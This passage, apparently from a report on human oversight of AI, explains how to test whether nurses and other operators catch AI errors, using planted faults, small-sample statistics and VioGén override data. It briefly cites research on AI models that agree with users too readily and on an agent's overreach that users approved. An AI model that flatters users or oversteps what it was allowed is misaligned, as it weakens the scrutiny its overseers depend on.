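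The tester also has to count how often nurses reject correct outputs. Recording where each failure occurred helps too, because a nurse who never saw the problem needs a different remedy from one who saw it but couldn't find the override.

Planting errors in live work gives the most realistic results, but it can do damage. A false "low risk" score on a real patient would be indefensible. A fake alert is less dangerous, but it can still draw a nurse away from someone who needs her. The invoice agent is easier to test, because software can present a planted payment as real and cancel it whatever the office worker decides. The software should reveal the fake as soon as she decides, so that she doesn't phone the supplier about it.

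### What 15 perfect results can show

For medical devices that could seriously harm someone if used wrongly, the US Food and Drug Administration expects manufacturers to identify the critical tasks, such as setting the dose on an infusion pump, and test them with representative users. These tests are good at revealing bad design, but a small test can't show that mistakes are rare.

Suppose 15 nurses each have to stop a faulty system, and all of them succeed. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 15 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

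(1 − p)^15 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

A true failure rate of 18% would therefore still produce a perfect result one time in 20. In a hospital with 500 nurses, the test can't rule out that about 90 of them would be unable to stop the system. Lower bounds require many more people:

| Users tested, with no failures | The true failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
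| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If even one of the 15 fails, the upper bound rises to about 28%.

Giving each of the 15 nurses 20 faults doesn't solve this problem, because the results aren't 300 independent tests. A nurse who misunderstands the stop button may fail all 20, and even if all 15 nurses understand it, that reveals little about the hundreds who haven't taken part. The calculation also assumes that the 15 resemble their colleagues, which is doubtful if they volunteered because they like new technology.

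Small tests remain useful for finding common flaws. If a label confuses one nurse in five, there is a 96% chance that it will confuse at least one of 15. If it confuses one in 20, the chance is only 54%. It therefore makes sense to use small groups to find and fix the common flaws first, then measure the error rate with a large group.

Comparing two designs also requires a large test. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 70% in the share of errors caught, a hospital would need roughly 90 planted errors per design, and more if the same few nurses judged them all. Many of the experiments on alerts and prompts were too small to detect differences that would matter at work.

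### Why override rates and satisfaction scores mislead

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. EDPS points out that this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about how independently the officers judged. The figure can't settle the question. Here are two invented nurses who also agree with their system 95% of the time, with 50 wrong scores among 1,000:

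| | Scores overridden | Wrong scores caught | Right scores rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Nurse B | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Nurse A catches 90% of the errors and nurse B catches 10%, but a manager who saw only their override rates would treat them alike. Setting a target for the override rate would make this worse, because nurse B could meet it by rejecting scores at random. Penda's "left in red" rate has a similar weakness, because an officer can lower it by rewording her notes.

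High satisfaction scores aren't evidence that operators catch an AI system's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted AI models that agreed with them too readily, and argue that interactions people find helpful can still weaken the scepticism that oversight needs. Yan's participants also felt highly in control while approving much of the agent's overreach. A hospital should still ask nurses what they think of a system, since they may stop using one they hate.

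A usability test comes closer, but it usually starts by telling people what to do. If a tester asks the nurse to stop the system and she finds the button in three seconds, that shows the button is easy to find. On the ward, nobody tells her when to press it. She has to notice the fault while doing something else and decide whether it is serious enough to justify an evening of manual checks.

Reviews of real cases can fill some of the gaps between planted tests. If 1% of the outputs that nurses accepted were wrong, an expert who rechecked a random 300 of them would find about three. The EDPS warns that such reviews come too late to help the people affected and can miss problems in small groups. It therefore recommends representative samples and closer checks on risky or uncertain cases.

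EDPS also recommends collecting complaints and appeals from the people a system affects. These can reveal mistakes that testers didn't think to plant, but only if someone knows enough to complain. A rejected job applicant may suspect that the software got her words wrong in the interview, but a patient with a wrongly low score probably doesn't know the score exists.
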